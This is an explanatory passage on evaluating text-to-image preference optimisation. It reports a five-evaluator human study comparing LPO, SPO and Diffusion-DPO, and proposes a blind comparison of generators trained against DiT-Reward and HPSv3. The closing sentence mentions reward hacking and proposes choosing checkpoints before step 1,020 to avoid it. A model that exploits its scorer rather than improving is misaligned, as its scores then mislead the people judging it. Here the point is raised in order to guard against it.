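LRM's developers had five expert evaluators compare generators trained with LPO, SPO and Diffusion-DPO. Each generator made four pictures for each of 200 prompts, and the evaluators scored every picture for general preference, visual appeal and prompt alignment. LPO scored higher than both other methods on all three, but its advantage in prompt alignment was smaller than on GenEval. The developers attribute this to the prompts, which they took half from the HPSv2 benchmark and half from DPG-Bench and had not chosen to test alignment specifically.

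The study confirms that people notice an overall improvement, but LPO and SPO differ in noise levels and training pairs as well as backbones. The evaluators did not rate spelling, counts or anatomy separately.

The comparisons involving DiT-Reward, DiNa-LRM and DRM rely on automatic scores and on pictures the researchers selected. Generators trained against DiT-Reward and HPSv3 already exist, so people could compare their pictures without knowing which scorer was used. The prompts could ask for short signs, exact numbers of objects and clearly visible hands. The pictures should come from checkpoints well before step 1,020 so that reward hacking doesn't decide the result.
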